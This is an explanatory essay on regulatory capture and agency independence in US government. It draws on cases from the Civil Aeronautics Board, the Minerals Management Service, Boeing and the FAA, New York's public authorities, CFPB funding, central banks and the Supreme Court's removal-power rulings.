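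This evidence supports a narrower claim than Stigler's. The truck limits show that an industry's competitors and customers can influence its regulation, which is different from the industry acquiring regulation for itself. Carpenter and Moss also point out that both of his examples came mostly from laws passed by legislatures. A legislature that passes a law because an industry wants it may be failing its voters, but it hasn't lost control of an agency.

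### Why the industry doesn't get everything

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman extended Stigler's argument by assuming that politicians want support from consumers as well as producers. Suppose an airline seat costs $200 to provide. At a fare of $200, 800 people fly, and each $100 increase in the fare reduces that number by 100. Each passenger's benefit is the difference between the most they would have paid and the fare. Suppose also that a dollar of airline profit earns a politician one and a half times as much support as a dollar of benefit to passengers.

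| Fare | Passengers | Airline's profit | Passengers' benefit | Politician's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 800 | $0 | $320,000 | 320,000 |
| $300 | 700 | $70,000 | $245,000 | 350,000 |
| $400 | 600 | $120,000 | $180,000 | 360,000 |
| $500 | 500 | $150,000 | $125,000 | 350,000 |
| $600 | 400 | $160,000 | $80,000 | 320,000 |

The airline wants a $600 fare, but a $400 fare is best for the politician. Cutting the fare from $600 to $500 costs the airline only $10,000 and gives passengers $45,000, so even a politician who favours the industry has a reason to cut it.

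The model's weakness is that it can fit almost any price between cost and the monopoly price, because nobody can observe how much support a dollar buys. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) quotes a later passage in which Peltzman wrote that capture theory seemed to fit trucking and occupational licensing but had trouble explaining the environmental regulation that was spreading when Stigler published.

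### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest by the industry's own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state what the public interest was, in terms that others could dispute. They should also show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's, and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused much of the shift. Evidence that a company had a motive or gained from the policy isn't enough.

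A letter that scholars and senators have long quoted as evidence of industry control does not meet this standard, because it records only one man's prediction. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because he expected the commission to come to see things the railroads' way as it got older.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. Industry can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules, which they call corrosive capture.

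The hardest part of defining capture is defining the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the statutes that Congress has passed and courts have upheld. On this definition, capture is a form of drift in which an industry pulls an agency away from what elected politicians enacted, so a bad law can't be evidence of a captured agency.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. It never let a new company join the major carriers, according to Stigler. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline and granted none.

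The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) did not control flights within a single state, so their fares allow a rough comparison. In 1974 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $18.75, while the CAB's fare from Chicago to Minneapolis, almost exactly the same distance, was $38.89. Differences in weather and traffic may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The evidence that the airlines caused this is weaker. Posner notes that they had supported regulation in the 1930s because they considered competition excessive. In 1971 the board let three large airlines agree among themselves to cut flights on some routes. But the 1938 law had told the board to promote the industry and prevent destructive competition, so the board could plausibly claim to be following its instructions. Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation comes closer than any other American case to meeting their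 standard, yet they still call proof of the industry's role "elusive".

The board's end also counts against the theory. Senate hearings in 1975 publicised the high fares. John Robson, President Ford's chairman, began to loosen the rules, and Alfred Kahn, an economist appointed by President Carter in 1977, went much further. Most of the large airlines opposed deregulation, but Congress passed it in October 1978. The law phased out the board's powers over routes and fares, and the CAB closed on January 1, 1985. An agency firmly under the airlines' control would hardly have helped to abolish itself, and the president needed only his ordinary power of appointment to change its policy.

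One explanation is that the airlines had less to lose than it seemed. Because they couldn't compete on price, they competed by adding flights and improving service, which used up much of the profit from high fares. Mahoney's *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* attributes deregulation partly to changes in how Congress was organised, which made it less able to supply this kind of regulation. These accounts could both be true, and both are consistent with the airlines having captured their regulator in the 1950s and gradually lost control of it by the 1970s.

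### The Minerals Management Service

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 men and releasing about four million barrels of oil over 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue.

Reports by the department's inspector general described employees accepting gifts from oil companies and having sexual relationships with industry staff. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, questions whether this behaviour shows that the industry had captured the agency. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarises his argument, most of the misconduct took place in the unit that collected revenue, which was in a different place from the safety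 regulators and did different work. Congress had spent years examining how well the MMS collected money but had paid little critical attention to safety.

This is a good reason not to treat the scandals as the cause of the spill, but it doesn't clear the safety staff of misconduct. According to a report published in May 2010, inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from companies they inspected. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there.

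There is also evidence that the industry resisted stricter rules. In 2009 the MMS proposed requiring companies to adopt formal safety management plans. BP, which owned the well, wrote that it didn't support such extensive regulation and that voluntary programmes were working. The government completed the rule only after the spill. However, commenting on a proposal is legal and public, and it is hard to know whether the agency would have finished the rule sooner without the objections.

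The public interest is disputed in this case as well. The law required the department to develop offshore oil quickly and also to protect the environment. *Why Agencies Fail* argues that the MMS was doing just what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. If so, the agency was part of something like an iron triangle and had not escaped its elected overseers. The case that corrosive capture occurred is fairly strong for the Louisiana inspectors but much weaker for the agency's rules as a whole. In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered the MMS split into three bodies to separate leasing, safety and revenue.

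### Officials who hope for industry jobs

The inspector who was negotiating for a job illustrates the usual worry about the "revolving door" between agencies and industry, which is that an official who wants to work for a company may go easy on it. But Posner thought the prospect of private employment could also make officials work harder, since they would want a reputation for ability.

Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found support for Posner's view. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices financial markets, and they followed the careers of 336 of its lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the commission sued the chief executive. Overall, lawyers who later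 joined private law firms had been tougher, but there were signs of leniency in parts of the sample.

Patent examiners seem to favor firms that might hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 percent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other applicants. Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

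The difference may come from what employers can see. A defence firm that watches a government lawyer win a difficult case can conclude that the lawyer would be useful to its clients. An examiner who rejects a weak application gives the firm that filed it no similar reason to hire them. Neither study assigned officials to careers at random, so ambitious lawyers may simply be both tougher and more employable.

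Officials appear to value the option of leaving for industry. Federal employees whose salary passes a threshold face limits on contacting their agency after they leave. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that unusually many salaries stopped just below that threshold. They estimated that in agencies that have broad regulatory powers and oversee well-paying industries, about a third of the affected officials gave up roughly 5 percent of their potential pay to stay below it. This is good evidence that officials want to keep the option, but it doesn't establish that they do favours for companies to get jobs.

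### Boeing and the regulator's need for knowledge

A regulator can also depend on an industry because the industry knows more. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking. From 2009, Boeing ran and paid a unit of about 1,500 employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw the unit. In 2019 the agency's acting head testified that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to take back all such work.

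Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had initially given Boeing's unit 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the MAX met safety rules. By November 2016 the unit had 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

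In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful. The FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this, and agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021, when it settled a criminal charge, that two of its pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

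An agency that makes a bad decision because a company lied to it is not captured in the ordinary sense, since it may still be trying to do what the law requires. But a House committee found in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions. In those cases, the law set a clear goal, safety, and Boeing pressed for decisions that the FAA's experts thought were at odds with it. This comes closer to meeting the standard for capture than anything known about the software.

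Congress was also responsible. Manufacturers lobbied for more delegation, and three weeks before the first crash Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to make fuller use of it. But in December 2020 Congress gave the FAA power to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and forbade companies to interfere with them. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

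Capture by money and dependence on a company's knowledge need different remedies. Limits on gifts and later employment can help with the first, but they would not have given the FAA a better understanding of the MAX's software. Limits on later employment might worsen the dependence if experienced engineers refused to join an agency that restricted their careers afterward. To check a company's claims, a regulator needs enough experts of its own, and it has to compete with the company to hire them.

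Shutting the industry out can also deprive a regulator of useful information. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* uses a formal model to distinguish lobbying that only changes a regulator's preferences from influence that also supplies such information. A company may produce more information if it expects some influence in return, so making the regulator immune to capture isn't always best for the politicians who oversee it. The model assumes, however, that the information reduces uncertainty, whereas Boeing had withheld the most important fact and the FAA had too little independent knowledge to notice.

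## What happens when a public authority has its own revenue?

A legislature can usually discipline an agency by threatening to cut its budget. A public authority is a corporation that a government creates to run something like a bridge, a port or an airport. The people who use the facility pay for it, so the budget threat is weak. Unlike the secret Saudi payments to the Contras, this money is legal and public, and legislators usually chose the arrangement themselves.

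### How an authority borrows

A charter sets out a public authority's powers and territory. Governors or mayors appoint its board, usually for fixed terms. The authority charges tolls, fares or rents, and sells bonds that it repays from this income. *United States Trust Company of New York v. New Jersey*, a 1977 U.S. Supreme Court opinion, describes an early example. In 1921, New York and New Jersey created what is now the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, but gave it no power to levy taxes or pledge either state's credit. Apart from some loans from the states, it had to borrow from the public and repay the debt from its own revenue.

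Investors who lend on these terms have reason to fear that politicians will later cut the tolls or build a free bridge nearby. To reassure them, the authority and the state make binding promises, called covenants. In 1925 New York and New Jersey promised not to authorise competing bridges or limit the tolls that the Port Authority needed to repay its bonds. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563* contains a similar promise to bondholders of the Triborough authority, which runs toll bridges and tunnels in New York City. For three of those bridges, the law rules out a competing road across the East River north of about 73rd Street until the authority has paid off the bonds.

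A new legislature can repeal an ordinary law. But the US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, so a promise to bondholders can bind later legislatures.

An authority can also prolong its life by borrowing again before it has repaid its first debt. Suppose a bridge earns $10 million a year after running costs. At 4 percent interest, that income can repay a 40-year loan of about $198 million. After 20 years the authority still owes $136 million, but traffic has grown and the bridge now earns $20 million a year. If the authority used all of this income to repay the debt, it could finish in about eight years and drop the toll. If it instead borrows $396 million for another 40 years, it can repay the old debt and have $260 million left for other projects. The tolls then continue until 60 years after the first loan, although voters may have approved only one bridge.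 Lenders usually demand a safety margin, which makes the real sums smaller.

### Robert Moses and the Triborough authority

Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road and park system, was never elected to public office. He joined the board of the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1934 and became its chairman in 1936, the year its first bridge opened. Under the original law, the authority would close once it had repaid its bonds. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) describes how Moses drafted amendments in the late 1930s that let the authority issue new bonds to replace old ones and pay for further projects. Caro says the legislators who passed them didn't understand what they meant. Moses also had the authority's powers written into its contracts with bondholders, so that a law reducing those powers might be unconstitutional.

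The authority then took over other bridges, and in 1946 it merged with the city's tunnel authority. Its tolls helped pay for the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which opened in 1939 and cost about $18 million, and the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge, which opened in 1964 and cost about $320 million. Caro put the cost of all the public works Moses completed in his various posts at $27 billion in 1968 dollars, but much of that came from federal, state and city budgets rather than tolls. The tolls also paid for a permanent staff of engineers who could have plans ready when federal money became available. Caro argues that Moses used the authority's legal work, insurance and bank deposits to reward politicians and their friends, which gave him leverage over the people who might have restrained him.

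Moses had power before he had much toll income. In 1934 President Roosevelt's interior secretary, Harold Ickes, tried to force him off the Triborough board by threatening to withhold federal money. Newspapers and civic groups defended Moses, and the administration backed down the next year. He still lost some fights after the tolls started coming in. In 1939 the War Department refused to let him build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan. Like Hoover with foreign intelligence, he was much weaker when he needed someone else's permission to start something new.

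Historians have challenged Caro's account of what Moses's autonomy changed. In *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), a collection edited by Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, Jackson argued that other American cities built highways and cleared poor neighbourhoods in the same decades, and that New York's later recovery depended on what Moses built. Since elected leaders elsewhere chose similar projects, and New York's mayors often wanted his, it is hard to blame the damage on one man or on the way his authority raised money. Jackson's argument is weaker against Caro's claim that a mayor who disagreed with Moses couldn't redirect the tolls. In 1966 Mayor John Lindsay tried to merge Triborough into a wider transport agency so that its surplus could support the subways. Moses opposed the plan, and it failed in the state legislature.

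Governor Nelson Rockefeller succeeded two years later. He had already accepted Moses's resignation from several state posts in 1962, after Moses again threatened to leave. Triborough was harder because its bondholders could sue. Their trustee was Chase Manhattan Bank, whose president was the governor's brother David. The bank sued, then settled in February 1968 on terms that gave the bondholders slightly more interest. On March 1 the state put Triborough under the new Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). Moses had supported the merger expecting an important role, but he received only a consultant's job.

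Caro thought the bondholders would probably have won in court. The settlement shows that the covenants protected the lenders, but Moses only as long as the lenders' trustee was willing to fight in court. The state didn't have to break the bond contracts to remove him. Triborough still exists as a legal body, but under the law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 552. Triborough bridge and tunnel authority*, the MTA's chairman and members automatically form its board. The MTA has since used surplus tolls to support public transport.

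### The covenant that two states couldn't repeal

The Port Authority's bondholders did go to court. In 1958 New Jersey legislators proposed making the authority take over rail passenger services between New Jersey and New York. The authority vigorously opposed the bill, which failed. It also added a promise to its bond contracts not to issue certain bonds for a new facility unless it first certified that they wouldn't materially damage its credit. These actions are better evidence that the authority pursued its own preferences than its later refusals to run trains, which followed a promise that the states themselves had made.

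In 1962, the authority agreed to take over a bankrupt commuter railway under the Hudson River, now called PATH, and to build the World Trade Center. To reassure investors, both legislatures promised that year not to spend the revenue behind the bonds on other passenger railways unless those lines could support themselves or total railway losses stayed below one-tenth of the authority's main reserve fund.

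| | 1962 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve fund | $69 million | $173 million |
| Permitted railway deficit | About $7 million | About $17 million |
| PATH's yearly deficit | $6.6 million (forecast) | $24.9 million |

PATH had kept its fare at 30 cents, and its losses used up the whole allowance. In 1974, during the oil crisis, both states repealed the covenant so that bridge and tunnel tolls could pay for more public transport. New York's legislature voted unanimously for the repeal. United States Trust, a bank that held Port Authority bonds and acted for other holders, sued.

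The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the bank by four votes to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a state could alter its own financial promises only if the change was reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. He thought the states could have modified the covenant instead of abolishing it, or taxed petrol or parking to pay for trains. The states had also known public transport was needed when they made the promise. He added that courts should be less willing to trust a state's judgment when the state would save money by breaking its promise.

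Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that the repeal had barely harmed anyone. The authority had missed no payments, its net revenue had doubled from $68 million in 1961 to $137 million in 1973, and the price of its bonds had fallen only briefly. The bank itself said the covenant would in practice restrict the states until about 2007. Brennan thought this meant one legislature had taken a major transport decision away from its successors.

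His evidence about the bondholders' losses is persuasive, but it doesn't fully answer Blackmun. Investors had lent money because the states promised not to do what they later did, and if such promises are easy to break, the next authority will pay more to borrow. The ruling also left the states free to buy out the bondholders' rights, and they had already removed the covenant for bonds sold after May 1973. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *United States Trust Company v. New Jersey (1977)* (2006) calls the decision a rare use of the Constitution's Contract Clause.

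It is also unclear how much public transport the covenant prevented. An investment witness at the trial, whose testimony Lone Dissent reproduces, said the Port Authority's revenues were "peanuts" compared with the cost of solving the transport problem. He was arguing for the bondholders, but New Jersey had also refused to pay more when the estimated cost of one planned extension rose sharply.

### Forty thousand special districts

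Public authorities overlap with a larger group that the Census Bureau calls special districts, local governments that provide one or a few services, such as irrigation or fire protection. Silva and Wintemute (2026), in *Government Organization Summary Report*, counted 40,199 of them in 2025, up from 39,555 in the 2022 census of governments. Census Bureau tables show 12,340 in 1952. The count includes many districts that have elected boards and levy taxes, and it excludes authorities that the bureau treats as part of another government, so it isn't a total for public authorities.

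Special districts have grown partly because states limit what ordinary local governments can raise. The Census Bureau's *From Municipalities to Special Districts* (2019) gives the example of residents who want better fire protection but can't legally fund it through their existing government. A new district gets around the limit. Residents may well want this, but it also makes the total cost of local government harder to see.

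Where boards are elected, few people vote. Scholars often put turnout in separate district elections at about 2 to 5 percent, though there is no reliable national count. In some districts, most residents can't vote. In 1973 the Supreme Court let a water storage district in California's Tulare Lake basin restrict voting to landowners and weight votes by land value. The dissenting justices noted that one company had enough votes to choose a majority of the board.

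Low turnout matters most if the few who vote want something different from everyone else. Christopher Berry found in *Imperfect Union* (2009) that local taxes were higher where more districts overlapped, and argued that each district answers mainly to the people who care most about its service. The wasteful dams had the same problem. But places that want more services may also create more districts, so the districts may not cause all of the difference. Megan Mullin's *Governing the Tap* (2009) compared water districts with cities that run their own water systems, and found that the effect of specialisation depended on how the institutions worked and how severe the local water problem was.

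### New York's reforms

New York passed two laws to make its authorities more accountable. The Public Authorities Accountability Act of 2005 required training for board members, independent audits and more financial disclosure, and set up an office to review authorities' budgets and practices. The Public Authorities Reform Act of 2009 made that office independent and gave it power to subpoena documents. The 2009 law also let the state comptroller, an elected official, review many contracts worth more than $1 million that authorities awarded without competition, and required board members to use their own judgment in the interests of the authority, its mission and the public.

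These laws mainly target secrecy and leave the authorities' revenue alone. The duty of independent judgment gives a board member a reason to refuse an improper request from a governor, but it could equally help a board resist a governor whom voters elected to change its policy.

An authority with its own money can still end up serving one politician. Tolls free the Port Authority, which runs the George Washington Bridge, from relying on state legislatures for its budget, but governors still choose its leaders. In September 2013, allies of Governor Chris Christie of New Jersey, including a senior official he had appointed to the authority, closed access lanes to the bridge to punish a mayor who hadn't endorsed Christie. The Supreme Court overturned two convictions in 2020 because the scheme hadn't aimed to obtain money or property.

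### Federal agencies outside the yearly budget

Congress has given some federal agencies similar freedom. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supports itself mainly with interest on the securities it owns and sends any surplus to the Treasury. It has had losses since September 2022 but hasn't needed Congress to keep it open. This financial independence is separate from the legal limits on dismissing its governors. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan noted that no federal bank regulator depends on ordinary appropriations.

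The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, gets its money from the Federal Reserve. Under the original law, its director could request whatever was "reasonably necessary" each year, up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The cap was about $734 million in 2022, and the bureau requested $641.5 million. It could keep what it didn't spend, and had saved nearly $340 million by September 2022.

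Lenders argued that this arrangement violated the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through appropriations made by law. The Court rejected their argument 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law need only identify a source of public money and the purpose for which an agency may spend it. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the bureau could "bankroll its own agenda" without congressional control.

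Thomas's reading fits the early laws he cited, including those that let customs officers and the Post Office keep fees. But Alito was right that Congress loses control when an agency has permanent funding, even if the arrangement is constitutional. Either chamber can stop annual funding by not approving it, while stopping permanent funding takes a new law.

But the CFPB has no bondholders, so Congress can change its funding with an ordinary law. In July 2025, Congress cut the funding cap from 12 to 6.5 percent, which would have reduced the 2022 maximum from $734 million to about $398 million.

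A bigger threat came from the bureau's own leadership. In November 2025 the Justice Department advised that the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which fund the bureau, meant its profits, and that it had none. Russell Vought, the acting director, then declined to request more money. Kaplinsky's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends this interpretation, but three federal trial judges have rejected it, according to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. They held that "earnings" meant revenue before expenses. After the first ruling, Vought requested $145 million for January to March 2026, according to Kaplinsky's *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed* (2026). The bureau appealed the second ruling in May. In the third ruling, in September, an Oregon judge also found that refusing to request money violated the separation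 of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, reported in June that an appeals court had separately blocked the administration from dismissing nearly two-thirds of the CFPB's staff. Even so, the bureau started only one public enforcement action in the year to June 2026 and closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory*. Permanent funding had protected the bureau from a hostile Congress but did little to protect it from a president who could choose its director.

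Both parties now want to change how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is funded. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore the bureau's full funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In September 2026 a House committee voted 28 to 21 for a Republican bill that would make the bureau ask Congress for money every year (Mondaq, *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill*).

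### Why a legislature might still choose it

Large projects take longer to build than most politicians stay in office. An authority that can count on 40 years of tolls can start a bridge without relying on next year's legislature to keep funding it, and the people who cross the bridge bear most of the cost. Yearly budgets are much less predictable than tolls. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in November that Congress was deadlocked three weeks before government funding ran out. The same issue described an emergency request for $50.1 billion to modernise air traffic control after a technical failure grounded flights nationwide. Yearly funding makes such long investments harder to plan, though it may not have caused that failure.

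The argument for giving regulators their own revenue is that it protects them from industry pressure. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court case that Congress designed the CFPB's funding to stop powerful companies from capturing the yearly budget process. Budget subcommittees have enough leverage over officials to make this a reasonable worry. But voters who think the regulator has gone too far also lose the budget as a means of control.

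The need to attract investors is a stronger argument for an authority's independence when it builds its first bridge than after it has repaid most of the cost. Investors need to know that tolls will cover the money they have already lent, but this doesn't require letting the board decide alone what to build next. An authority that depends on tolls also has a reason to prefer profitable bridges to trains that lose money, even if the region needs the trains more. A legislature could honour every existing bond and still require its own approval before the authority borrows for anything new. The Port Authority case doesn't rule this out, because the Court accepted that the states could change the terms for future bonds.

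## When is an agency made independent on purpose, and is that justified?

Toll authorities are independent largely because their investors insist on it. Legislators also give independence to agencies that don't borrow money, usually because they don't trust the next president or minister to direct them.

Until 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had most of the tools used to insulate an agency from elected control. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), its commissioners served staggered terms, and the law limited how many could belong to one party. They also had for-cause removal protection, which limited when they could be dismissed.

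Staggered terms delay a new president in appointing a majority of an agency's board. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. If every governor served a full term, a president would fill two seats in four years and wouldn't have chosen a majority until near the end of a second term. Governors often leave early, so most presidents fill more seats than this.

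Party limits do little if a president can find friendly members of the other party. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel argued in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018) that the limits now matter more because the parties have moved further apart.

A fixed term without removal protection is also weak. It limits how long an official can stay but guarantees no minimum, which is why presidents could dismiss two FBI directors before their ten years were up. Custom can sometimes protect officials' independence when the law does not. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the Securities and Exchange Commission's statute contains no removal protection, but its members had generally been independent in practice.

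### Why legislators give up control

One reason to make an agency independent is that politicians can't always keep a promise they would like to make. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and economists soon applied it to inflation. Suppose a government values each percentage point of unexpected inflation at 4, because it briefly creates jobs, and counts the harm from inflation as half the square of the inflation rate. If people expect no inflation, the government does best with 4 percent, which brings a benefit of 16 and a harm of 8.

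Once people expect 4 percent inflation, the benefit disappears but the harm remains. The government won't go back to zero, because inflation 4 points lower than people expected would do 16 units of harm through lost jobs. A central bank that doesn't care about the short-term gain chooses zero from the start. People come to expect zero, and the country avoids the harm with no more unemployment than before.

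Another reason is expertise. A legislature may delegate to an agency because its officials know more, but they have to want to learn the work. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) uses a formal model to show that officials who care about policy will develop expertise if they have secure jobs and some discretion, so the legislature gets experts with strong opinions about policy.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that frequent replacement of staff can harm public services. Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. A change of party led to more replacement of school staff and lowered test scores by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. The winner of a close election is nearly random, so the comparison is fairly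 convincing for Brazilian schools, but it is less informative about American agencies, where new presidents have replaced far fewer people.

Terry Moe, the critic of the "congressional dominance" argument, offered a less flattering explanation in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). A group that wins a new programme knows that its opponents may hold power after the next election, so it wants rules that protect the programme from them, even if those rules make the agency harder to run. The opponents usually have enough votes to make demands too, and they may ask for procedures that weaken the agency. Moe thought this explained why Congress creates so many agencies that are badly designed for their jobs.

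David Lewis's data fit this account. For *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he examined US agencies set up between 1946 and 1997 and recorded whether each was outside the cabinet departments, whether a board ran it, and whether its leaders had fixed terms or needed particular qualifications. Congress was more likely to insulate a new agency when the other party held the presidency, and less likely when the president's party had a large majority in Congress. In a 2002 study of 425 agencies, William Howell and Lewis also found that agencies the executive branch created on its own were less insulated than those Congress created by statute.

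If legislators cared only about expertise, the president's party shouldn't matter so much when they decide whether to make an agency independent. But legislators can both distrust the president and want expertise, and Lewis measured how agencies were designed, not how they behaved. Richardson's comparison of the FTC with two ordinary executive agencies suggests that insulated agencies don't necessarily have more autonomy.

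### Do independent central banks keep inflation down?

Central banks are the best test of the case for insulation because inflation is easy to measure. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to come without economic harm.

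But the countries with independent banks may have had low inflation for other reasons. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s, and a public that hates inflation will probably protect its central bank and punish politicians who let prices rise. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the cause was a financial industry that opposed inflation and defended the central bank. He also found that independent banks didn't bring inflation down with less unemployment than other banks did, which they should have done if people believed their promises more readily. This is a problem for the theory that independence works through credibility. Independent bankers may instead be more willing to raise interest rates.

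Larger datasets have helped with part of the problem. Ana Carolina Garriga's *Central Bank Independence in the World* (2016) covers 182 countries from 1970 to 2012, so researchers can compare the same country before and after it changes its law. Using data on 118 developing countries, Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez's *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020) found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation, especially in more democratic countries. Comparing a country with itself removes fixed differences such as memories of hyperinflation, but it can't rule out that a country reforms its central bank just when its voters lose patience with inflation.

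Turkey, by contrast, weakened its central bank's independence. President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. The bank began cutting rates in September 2021, when inflation was near 20 percent, and official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere that year, but few countries had inflation close to Turkey's. Overall, the evidence suggests that independence probably lowers inflation somewhat, though likely by less than the comparison of 16 countries suggested.

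### From a postmaster to the FTC

The US Constitution says how the president appoints senior officials but doesn't say who may dismiss them. In 1876 Congress barred presidents from removing postmasters without the Senate's consent. President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held the law unconstitutional. He reasoned that a president who must see that the laws are carried out has to be able to remove the people who carry them out for him.

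Nine years later the Court made an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving one of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt because the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and in their view exercised "no part of the executive power".

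That description was always doubtful, because the FTC investigated companies and brought charges against them. The Court later narrowed the exception. It struck down removal protection for the single directors of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

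### The argument over accountability

Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on the Constitution's grant of executive power to one president. He argued that the framers wanted a single person in charge so that voters would "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". An FTC commissioner makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies under about 80 statutes, and voters can't remove her. Roberts reasoned that if the president can't remove her either, no one elected by the whole country is responsible for what she does. He also relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 treated the power to dismiss department heads as belonging to the president.

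Roberts doubted that insulated agencies were really independent. Drawing on a 2001 article that Justice Elena Kagan wrote as a professor, he argued that protecting an agency from the president tends to make it more obedient to Congress. The FTC's history gives him some support, because its cases followed the politics of its Senate subcommittee. But this weakens his complaint about accountability, because an agency that obeys Congress is under the control of elected politicians, even if they are not the ones the Constitution puts in charge.

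Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to Paul, Weiss, she argued that Congress could limit the removal of commissioners, citing the Constitution's text and history, the Court's precedents and 140 years of consistent practice. She read the debates of 1789 more narrowly than Roberts did. In her view, they settled whether a president could dismiss an official when Congress had set no limits, but not whether Congress could set any. Roberts replied that Congress can't take away part of a power the Constitution gives the president.

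Sotomayor also defended the reasons for insulating agencies, warning that the ruling would disrupt those Congress had created to decide technical questions on nonpartisan grounds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a statement from the bench, she said the ruling could lead to "submission, instability, and even oppression" (WTTW News, *Supreme Court Says Fed’s Cook Can Keep Her Job for Now*, 2026).

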